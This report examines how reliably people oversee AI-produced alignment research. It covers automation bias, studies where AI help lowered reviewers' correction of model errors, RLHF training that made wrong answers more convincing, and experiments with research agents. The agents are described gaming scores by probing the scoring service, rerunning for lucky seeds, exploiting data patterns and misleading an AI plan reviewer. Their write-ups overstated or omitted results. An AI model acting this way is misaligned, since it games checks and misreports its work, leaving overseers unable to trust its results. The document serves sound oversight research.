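Psychologists studied the second outcome in cockpits and other automated settings long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained both in terms of attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work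 competes with the automated task for attention. Ben shows automation bias if he adopts the second model's verdict without looking for evidence himself, and complacency if he has three other reviews to finish and stops opening the agent's logs.

### Accuracy when the model is wrong

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how AI help changes people's judgement on tasks like those that overseers of AI systems face. Raters judged whether an AI assistant's last message in a conversation was deceptive, whether a log showed an agent behaving suspiciously, or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Other tasks were factual and reasoning questions. The study covers 3,957 items and 35,613 judgements by 416 paid online raters. For each item, three raters answered without help, three with one form of help, and three with another.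 Shi and colleagues treated each group of three as a committee and took its most common answer as the committee's answer.

In the first form of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Raters saw the answers in random order and did not see how confident the model was in each. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for the rater.

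Shi and colleagues also had the models answer every item alone, and then split the items by whether the model had been right. They call a committee's accuracy on the items the model got wrong q0, and its accuracy on the items the model got right q1. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

overall accuracy = (share the model gets wrong × q0) + (share the model gets right × q1)

An overseer is there to correct the model, so q0 matters most. A person who is right only when the model is right can't correct its mistakes. The table shows the results per 100 items with the three candidate answers.

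| | Items | Committee right, no help | Committee right, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 34.7 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Model right | 65.3 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| All | 100 | 62.5 | 61.7 |

With AI help, the committees' overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of the model's errors they corrected (q0) fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Per 100 items, they corrected between five and six fewer of the model's errors and gained almost as many right answers on items the model had already answered correctly. Those gains are of little use to a team that already has the model's answers.

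With the second form of help, q0 also fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. This help looks successful if one considers only overall accuracy, which rose from 62.5% to 64.5% because a rise of 11.5 percentage points in q1 more than offset that fall.

Overall accuracy also becomes a worse measure of q0 as models improve. If a model were wrong on only five items in 100, the same 16-point fall in q0 would reduce the number of right answers by less than one per 100, and a rise of less than one point in q1 would offset it. A team that tests its reviewers on a typical sample of a good agent's work could therefore see no change in accuracy while its reviewers become much worse at correcting the agent.

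The fall in q0 also limits what people and models could achieve together. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided committee would have been right on 78.0%, but someone choosing between Sonnet and the aided committee would have been right on only about 72%. Nobody can choose that well yet. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, and even the best rule for choosing in each combination did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone.

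### How the right answer got lost

One purpose of offering several candidates was to help raters recognise when the model's top-ranked one was wrong, but they rarely did. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on a task about which of two replies a user had preferred. Random guessing would have done much better, since both tasks have two possible answers.

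The raters never saw the ranking, so they could not have been following it. The rationale for the wrong answer may have persuaded them, or the wrong answer may have looked more plausible to people as well as to the model. The second explanation must be part of the reason, since even unaided committees were right on well under half of the items that the model got wrong. But it doesn't explain why committees with help did worse than unaided ones.

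One deception item shows how a rationale can mislead. An assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that presumed its user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters correctly called this reply deceptive. The AI help labeled it not deceptive, with the rationale that the assistant had truthfully said it didn't know, and two of the three raters with help chose that answer. The rationale is sensible if one reads only the last reply. Raters had to compare that reply with the earlier answer to see the problem, and the rationale gave them a reason to skip the comparison.

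Breaking a question into parts can have the same effect while making the rater feel more thorough. On the cultural knowledge questions, the model filled in 96% of the answers to the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the rater to answer. The raters mostly reviewed the model's work, although they were supposed to supply what it lacked. In one comparison of two replies, every smaller question came with a confident answer, nearly all of these answers favoured the same reply, and all three raters chose it. The unaided raters had all chosen the other reply, which the original user preferred. Raters with help took up to 347 seconds on this item, while unaided raters took at most 80. Across the tasks, large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

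Help also made committees worse at recognizing when detailed plans for a household robot were unsafe. They were right about the unsafe plans 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. They became more accurate on the safe plans, but a team that cares more about missing a dangerous plan than about refusing a harmless one would consider the overall result worse.

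### How much of the fall to attribute to the help

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026. They describe the differences between conditions as observational because their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. The model's help is still the most likely cause, although the size of its effect is uncertain. Raters with help did worse than the others where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as people who follow a model would. If they had only been less careful or less able, they would probably have done worse on every kind of item.

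The result also held when Shi and colleagues gave all eight sets of items equal weight and scored individual raters, so it doesn't come from the largest set alone. In that analysis, accuracy on items the model got wrong fell by 12.6 points with the candidate answers and by 10.8 points with the smaller questions.

Some of the model's apparent errors may not be errors. Shi and colleagues required the reference answers for each set of items to be at least 90% accurate. If one answer in ten were wrong and the model had been right each time, ten of its 35 errors per 100 items would disappear, and raters who agreed with it on those items would have been right. That is an extreme case, but some items are debatable. In one, a trading agent buys shares after insider tips and then reports that it considered the tips but did not act on them directly. The reference answer is that this report is not deceptive,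 because it discloses the tips. All three raters with help called it deceptive, and a careful reader might agree with them. Many judgements in alignment research are similarly debatable, which makes q0 hard to measure there.

The assistants also couldn't search the web, though the models that Shi and colleagues used for comparison could on two of the sets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, the candidate answers reduced committee accuracy by 26.3 points. A researcher's assistant would normally be able to search, so this loss is probably exaggerated. But it can explain at most a quarter of the fall in q0, because Sonnet got about four-fifths of these questions right, and its errors on them make up only about 56 of the roughly 1,370 items it got wrong. The other set, on cultural knowledge, had the same mismatch and may have contributed more.

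This study differs from alignment research mainly in its participants, who came from a pool of online workers who do AI-related tasks and had no stake in the answers. An experienced alignment researcher would probably correct more of a model's errors without help, and might be better at resisting a plausible rationale. Nobody has run the same comparison on researchers. Help can also be valuable to people who lack knowledge that the model has. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups differently, which were drawn from legislation and medical sources. Before they had help, committees answered only 38% of the held-out questions in this set correctly.

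### Critics that point to a fault

An older experiment at OpenAI is among the best evidence that AI can help reviewers catch more errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model to criticise code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so that the researchers would know where the bugs were. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They spent around 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals.

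The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, but also to their not knowing particular Python libraries and to the difficulty of some bugs. Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did.

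Contractors working with the critic were about as complete as the critic alone, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. The measure closest to q0 would be how often a contractor caught a bug that the critic had missed, with and without the critic's comments on the screen. If people mostly edit a machine-written list, that rate could fall even as they catch more bugs overall. The critic was still clearly worth having for a team that could otherwise rely only on contractors.

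McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, they had a person review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without critiques, only 6% had their ratings lowered as much. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and people who saw a critique may have accepted some false complaints. Nobody had inserted faults in these answers, so there was no independent list of faults to check the critiques against.

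A critique may help more than a finished answer because it gives the reviewer something to test. The critic that McAleese and colleagues studied attached each comment to a quoted passage. If it flags a line of code for letting users open files outside a permitted folder, the reviewer can run the line to check. The reviewer can't run a similar test on a rationale for calling a message deceptive. McAleese and colleagues worked with short pieces of code, and warned that real bugs can spread across many lines and that inserted bugs differ from those that models make. Faults in a research argument differ even more from the bugs they tested, because a critic can't point to a specific line when the fault is that an author didn't consider another measure.

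Later work has found that the benefit depends on the task and on what people see. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which splitting tasks into parts helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

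### Wrong answers that look right

The number of errors a reviewer catches also depends on the work under review. Developers often train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This rewards a model for answers that people approve of, including some wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

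Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained models on two kinds of reward, one learned from judgements of arguments like these and one from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programs, they had too few human ratings to learn a reward from. They noticed that people usually judged a program by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

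Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People caught 59% of the wrong answers in the first row before training, but only 35% after. They worked at least as hard after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

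Training changed the models' wrong answers. On the reading task, the trained models argued consistently and supported their arguments with invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which people noticed easily. The programs written by trained models contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first and were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself.

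These models were small by 2024 standards, and the people judging them had limited time, so the result doesn't show how often today's models mislead researchers who have a day to check something. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. If a developer trained research agents on reviewers' approval, and the reviewers always checked the same things, the agents could get better at passing those checks without getting better at research. Suppose reviewers like Ben always rerun the code and look for a comparison with a baseline. Training would favour papers with working code and a baseline, including papers whose baseline is too weak for the comparison to be meaningful.

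This also makes a reviewer's past record a poor guide to how many of a new agent's errors they will catch. Ben may have caught 60% of an earlier agent's errors, but that rate depends on both Ben and the agent. A new agent that makes fewer obvious mistakes could lower it even if he has lost no skill and has no AI help. A team also can't count on a tool that detects flawed work to warn it. Wen and colleagues tried one that had almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model's programs, but it did little better than guessing on their trained models.

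### More work for each reviewer

These experiments all gave people one item at a time, but reviewers at work have a queue, and AI agents make it longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, they were proposing 44.3 code changes a month per active developer, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

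The company made 3.1 times as many changes as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because the total also grew, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose to about nine times what it had been.

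The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those changes may have been read carefully and needed no comment. But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers probably gave each one less attention. Changes that the company had labelled as AI-written attracted about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval, so reviewers did not seem to be approving AI-written work in particular with less scrutiny.

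AI developers show a similar decline in their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes, and to 46% on changes with no visible signs of AI. Comments became rarer on both, so reviewers probably had less attention to give to any change, though some of the second group may also have been AI-written. These projects are closer to alignment research than the software company's are, but the figures don't measure how many faults reviewers missed.

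*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and its interviews suggest that the growing volume of material to review may be one reason. Most also said that they check whether comments from AI reviewers are valid, which guards against false alarms but not against faults the AI doesn't mention. A busy reviewer who reads a model's summary instead of the code has competing tasks, which Parasuraman and Manzey associate with complacency, and is relying on the kind of help that lowered q0 in Shi's study.

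Yet the code at He's company did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. We would expect more reverts if much more faulty code had been getting through, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The decline is also consistent with automated reviewers now catching most of what people used to catch, or with human comments never having stopped many serious bugs.

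A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. A fault that crashes the product within a day is likely to be reverted, but one that makes the code harder to maintain may take years to show, and developers may repair other faults with a new change instead. At the company, bug-fixing changes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were in old code or in new AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, and they note that neither measure covers incidents or defects that nobody has repaired.

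Researchers would learn even less from reverts in alignment work. The coding agent in Ana and Ben's team inflated the honesty score by discarding unfinished answers, but the program ran without errors and no user complained. Nobody would have had a reason to revert the line that discarded those answers, so a team that used reverts to judge its code review would have counted that line as a success.

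## What errors AI-produced alignment research contains, and whether reviewers find them

Researchers have found real faults in work by AI agents that are similar to the invented example of a line of code that discarded unfinished answers. Much of the evidence comes from two experiments at Anthropic in which agents tried to raise a score on an alignment problem. Other groups have given agents open research questions or asked them to invent a training method.

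### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one. The weak model makes many mistakes, and the challenge is to train the strong model to do better than the weak one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this training problem to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

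The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of test items, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student instead learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 75%, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75.

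The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for it and scored 0.23. Nine agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings on a forum, scored 0.97 within five days. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison gave the agents two advantages. They could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and an agent that keeps whatever scores best on the test items will partly fit those items. The improvement wasn't limited to those items, though, because the agents' best method also worked when Wen and colleagues applied it to mathematics and programming data. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

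Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to test, on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a method that had scored 0.78 on smaller models. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the larger model's own preferences, since they tried only one way of asking for them. But they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which the agents found them. A safety assessment that cited the 0.78 as evidence about production models would have been badly wrong, although the number was correct.

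### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents' methods raised the score without solving the problem, and none of the researchers had predicted them.

In the mathematics task, a model had to judge whether proposed answers were correct. The agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one, so they could label answers by counting how often each one appeared. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had collected solutions from several models so that one model's style wouldn't give the labels away. The agents learned to group the solutions by the model that had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests and ran the programs, which is a good way to find out whether a program works but avoids the question of how to learn from a weak teacher.

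Other tricks exploited the scoring service. An agent could submit its predictions, change one answer and submit them again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. The agents used this method to work out the labels of the five items they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values, kept the copy that happened to score highest, used it to train the next set of copies and repeated the process.

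Wen and colleagues do not explain how they discovered each trick, but scores alone would not have exposed them all. Methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on a second set of test problems, chosen to differ from the training problems. Somebody had to look at the agents' work to see that it didn't address the question. After the environment was patched, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

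Wen and colleagues report spending "far less time understanding and verifying" the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. This is useful firsthand evidence, but they don't report how many hours they spent or estimate how many faults they missed. They had designed the task, and two of them had just spent a week on it by hand, so they were unusually well prepared to check the work.

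### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score.

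The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result that the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model's result on just one benchmark does not improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

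According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. These results are much stronger evidence of transfer than those of the April experiment.

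For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They addressed seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat that human method.

However, the agents mostly tested ideas and revised them, which the researchers could not do. The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

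Averages can also make the difference between agents and human researchers look larger than it is. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over runs that each kept their best method, and that human researchers closed 20%, averaged over six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one of the six people closed more than 60% of the gap.

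The agents sometimes cheated here too. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method.

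Those 39 are the cases the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning. Nobody planted known cases of cheating to see how many the monitor would miss.

Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that agents' methods can work on a production-scale model. However, the agent was trying to improve results on the same Petri audit that measured its success, so it might have done less well on a different one.

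### Research without a score to raise

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question but no score, and the experts rejected both papers. The paper not yet described here was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old, in models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent tried several signals from inside such a model, found that none worked and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and scored the paper 1 out of 6. An AI reviewer had already told the agent that six hand-designed statistics could not support it.

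The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never looked for a better approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it also ran tests too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new.

Some checks inside these runs did work. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught the error each time. The built-in AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, but none of the drafts was good, so its rejections don't show whether it could tell a good paper from a bad one.

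Agents' write-ups have been less candid in other work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models invent a training method. The test concerned AI capabilities rather than alignment, but it involved much of the same work. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, but the model's write-up claimed that it did.

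Both models had rerun nearly identical training and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed heavily from existing work. Owen and Bye note that these accounts were not directly false. A reader might have checked each sentence, found no errors, and still been misled, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

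Newer models' work still needs checking. Epoch AI's Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the group's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for employees.

Published papers make AI systems look more reliable than they are because failed attempts rarely appear. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed partway through, and the fourth passed human and AI review at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

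### Where a checker could see each fault

The table lists the main faults from these experiments and the places where a checker could most easily have noticed them.

| Fault | Who reported it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the luckiest of several similar runs | Wen, Chen, Owen and Bye | Log of all runs, or a fresh run |
| Worked out test answers from changes in the score | Wen | Log of submissions |
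| Used patterns in the data and ignored the weak teacher | Wen | Code, with the original question in mind |
| Tested on hand-picked or artificial examples | Kirgis | The paper |
| Concluded more than the tests could support | Kirgis | The paper |
| Presented borrowed ideas as new | Owen and Bye | Earlier research and the agent's reasoning |

The first fault appeared in three separate experiments and in models from two companies. It is one of the easiest to catch, because a team can repeat the final run with new random values and see whether the score falls. Human researchers also keep lucky results, and the same check works on their research.

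The data patterns are harder to catch because rerunning the experiment would produce the same high score. A checker has to remember that the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher and ask whether the method needed the teacher. The faults in Kirgis's papers were visible in the text, but only to an expert.

### Why errors might gather where reviewers are weakest

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-produced alignment research will be harder to find than those in human research. They set aside deliberate sabotage by AI systems because they think the problem would arise even if the agents were honest.

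In the 2024 experiment on reading questions and short programs, training for approval made wrong answers harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues expect such training to leave research agents mostly with the mistakes that reviewers miss. In many sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment research, correction may come too late, because a wrong assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

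The April experiment shows a similar process with a score in place of a human judge. The agents' faults tended to be ones the score could not detect, and some also went undetected on the second set of test problems. In Kirgis's papers, AI reviewers and human experts noticed many of the same faults, which seems to be evidence against this pattern. However, those agents received reviews while they worked but were not trained to please the reviewers, so the papers are a poor test of what such training would do.

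Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The April tricks partly fit this expectation. None of the researchers foresaw them, and few people would try grouping programs by the model that wrote them. But keeping lucky runs, hand-picking examples and generalising from a few failures are familiar human faults. So far, reviewers have had more trouble predicting agents' faults than understanding them once found.

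Agents also produce a lot of research, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents proposed far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Spending one hour on each of the 1,601 attempts would take a researcher 40 working weeks. The team could skip most of that work because they needed to trust only a few winning methods. A safety assessment can't always ignore the other attempts, because its conclusion may depend on how many failed and why.

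Another of their reasons is that research by similar agents may share weaknesses. The agents' methods did resemble each other. In the August experiment, 98% of the proposals on sycophancy involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In the April experiment, agents that weren't each given a different starting direction soon concentrated on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the similarity in their experiment to the published literature, which human researchers also follow. Similar methods don't always fail together, and neither experiment measured whether these did.

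The cases don't yet support the last reason, that agents may solve alignment problems with arguments people can't follow. Wen and colleagues could understand their agents' ideas, including the strange ones, although they expect this to change if developers reward only results. Nguyen and David Africa struggled to read the papers they reviewed because they were badly written. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Poor writing can also hide faults, but a team can at least ask the agent to rewrite the paper.

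### Sound papers and a wrong assessment

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, their evidence adds up to a strong case. But they might all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory were wrong, it would undermine all ten, even if each paper stated the assumption and reasoned correctly from it.

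Suppose a team begins with even odds that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the team treats the papers as independent, it calculates odds of 1,024 to 1 against scheming, or a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after all the results are in, there is still a 20% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case they provide no evidence about the model and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then about 10% (20% of 50%, plus a tiny amount for the case in which the theory is right). Even if the team interpreted every paper correctly, it would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 100.

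A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time has no reason to object to any of them. The mistake appears only when somebody looks for what all ten have in common, and it may be nobody's job to do that. Bowkis and colleagues note that a team could ask an agent to choose a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine. The team would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

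None of the experiments tested this part of the argument, because none combined many results into a decision about safety. The shared assumption is easy to find in a worked example, but real papers may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. For example, the April result on small models differed from the result on Sonnet 4.0. Ten papers on weak supervision that all used the same small models could each be correct without showing whether the methods work on a larger one.

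### Whether checking is easier than producing

If alignment research is easier to check than to produce, a team could delegate most of it and still catch the faults, even if its members had lost some skill at producing it. Wen and colleagues' remark about the time they spent supports this view, as do the AI reviews in Kirgis's study, which identified many of the faults that the agents had failed to avoid or repair.

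AI checkers are also improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced a benchmark of errors in policy evaluation, the study of whether government policies work. The best AI checkers found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and roughly five in six by February 2026. In July, one model found 99% of the errors in the part of the benchmark where each paper had a single error. The cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

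An alignment team could probably get similar help with known kinds of mistakes, such as an invalid statistical test or a table that doesn't match the code. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott scored the checkers against a list of error types drawn up in advance, and no one had listed the tricks in the April experiment. Reviewers also can't use a list of error types to decide whether a correct result is relevant.

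Reviewing research can take far less time than producing it, but the verdict can depend heavily on who does the review. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

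Researchers have proposed making hard judgements easier by breaking them into smaller ones, or by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues agree this could help, but point out that some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgements, and that the answers would be hard to recombine if they shared assumptions. A known danger of debate is that an argument can be so long and tangled that nobody can find its flaw. Irving, a co-author of Bowkis, thinks later experiments have been too weak to detect this problem.

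Benchmarks are another way to reduce reliance on human judgement. In the blog version of their study, Chen and colleagues argue that their task is relatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the paper, they claim more carefully that benchmarks chosen in advance decide this, instead of open-ended human judgement. The paper's version is right, because people still chose the benchmarks and judged whether each was a good measure of deception or sycophancy.

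Even so, examining ten sets of benchmarks closely before the agents start is far easier than judging 1,601 methods afterwards. The August results suggest that this arrangement can work when the benchmarks are varied. Agents that worked towards only one benchmark did not find methods that carried over to others. Agents that worked towards several did, and their results in the Petri audits improved along with their scores. When a failure is well defined and has several good benchmarks, reviewers can have good reason to trust a method they could never have invented.

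The reply is much weaker when there is no good benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Their own benchmarks are also proxies for behaviour in real use, and a method that passes all of them could still damage an ability nobody measured. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

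A benchmark also can't show whether the evidence as a whole justifies releasing a model. That decision depends on how much each result reveals about the new model and which assumptions the results share. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. If they are right, delegation will leave people with more of the judgements that are hardest to check, and a flaw in one evaluation could affect every method that agents develop with it.

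### Errors found and errors missed

These experiments count only the faults that somebody found. Chen's monitor confirmed 39 cases of cheating, which could be nearly all of them or only the obvious ones. Kirgis's main agents caught all five of the false reports that the researchers know about, but the count would omit any that both the agents and the researchers missed. None of the experiments measured how many errors an alignment team's reviewers catch, or how accurately its members know who has checked what. They therefore show that AI-produced research contains serious faults and that reviewers can find some of them, but they can't show whether delegation has made reviewers worse at finding them.

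In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues listed studies of teamwork and review as work still to do. One study would give teams of non-experts and AI agents a research problem that experts have already solved, vary how the teams divide and review the work, and count how often they reach the right result. In another, one group would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second group would search for them with AI help. The first group would know where every hidden error was, so the researchers could count the ones the second group missed.

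## Why several checks can miss the same error

A team that doesn't know how many errors a reviewer misses can ask a second person to review the same work. If Ana and Ben each miss 40% of the errors in an agent's analyses, the team might expect only 16% of the errors (40% of 40%) to get past both of them. That is correct only if their checks are independent, meaning that each checker's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on how the error arose or on what the other concluded. If Ben tends to miss the same errors as Ana, more than 16% will get past both.

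### The chance that both checkers miss

Error correlation (r) measures how much two checkers tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same errors.

Suppose each checker misses a share m of the errors. By coincidence alone, both would miss m² of them. If they always miss the same errors, both miss m, which is m − m², or m(1 − m), more than coincidence would produce. The correlation is the actual excess divided by this largest possible excess, so:

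chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The table uses m = 0.4. The two middle values of r come from Shi and colleagues, who measured an error correlation of 0.41 between unaided people and a model, and 0.60 between Anthropic's and Google's models.

| r | Both miss | Share of Ana's misses that Ben catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.41 | 26% | 35% |
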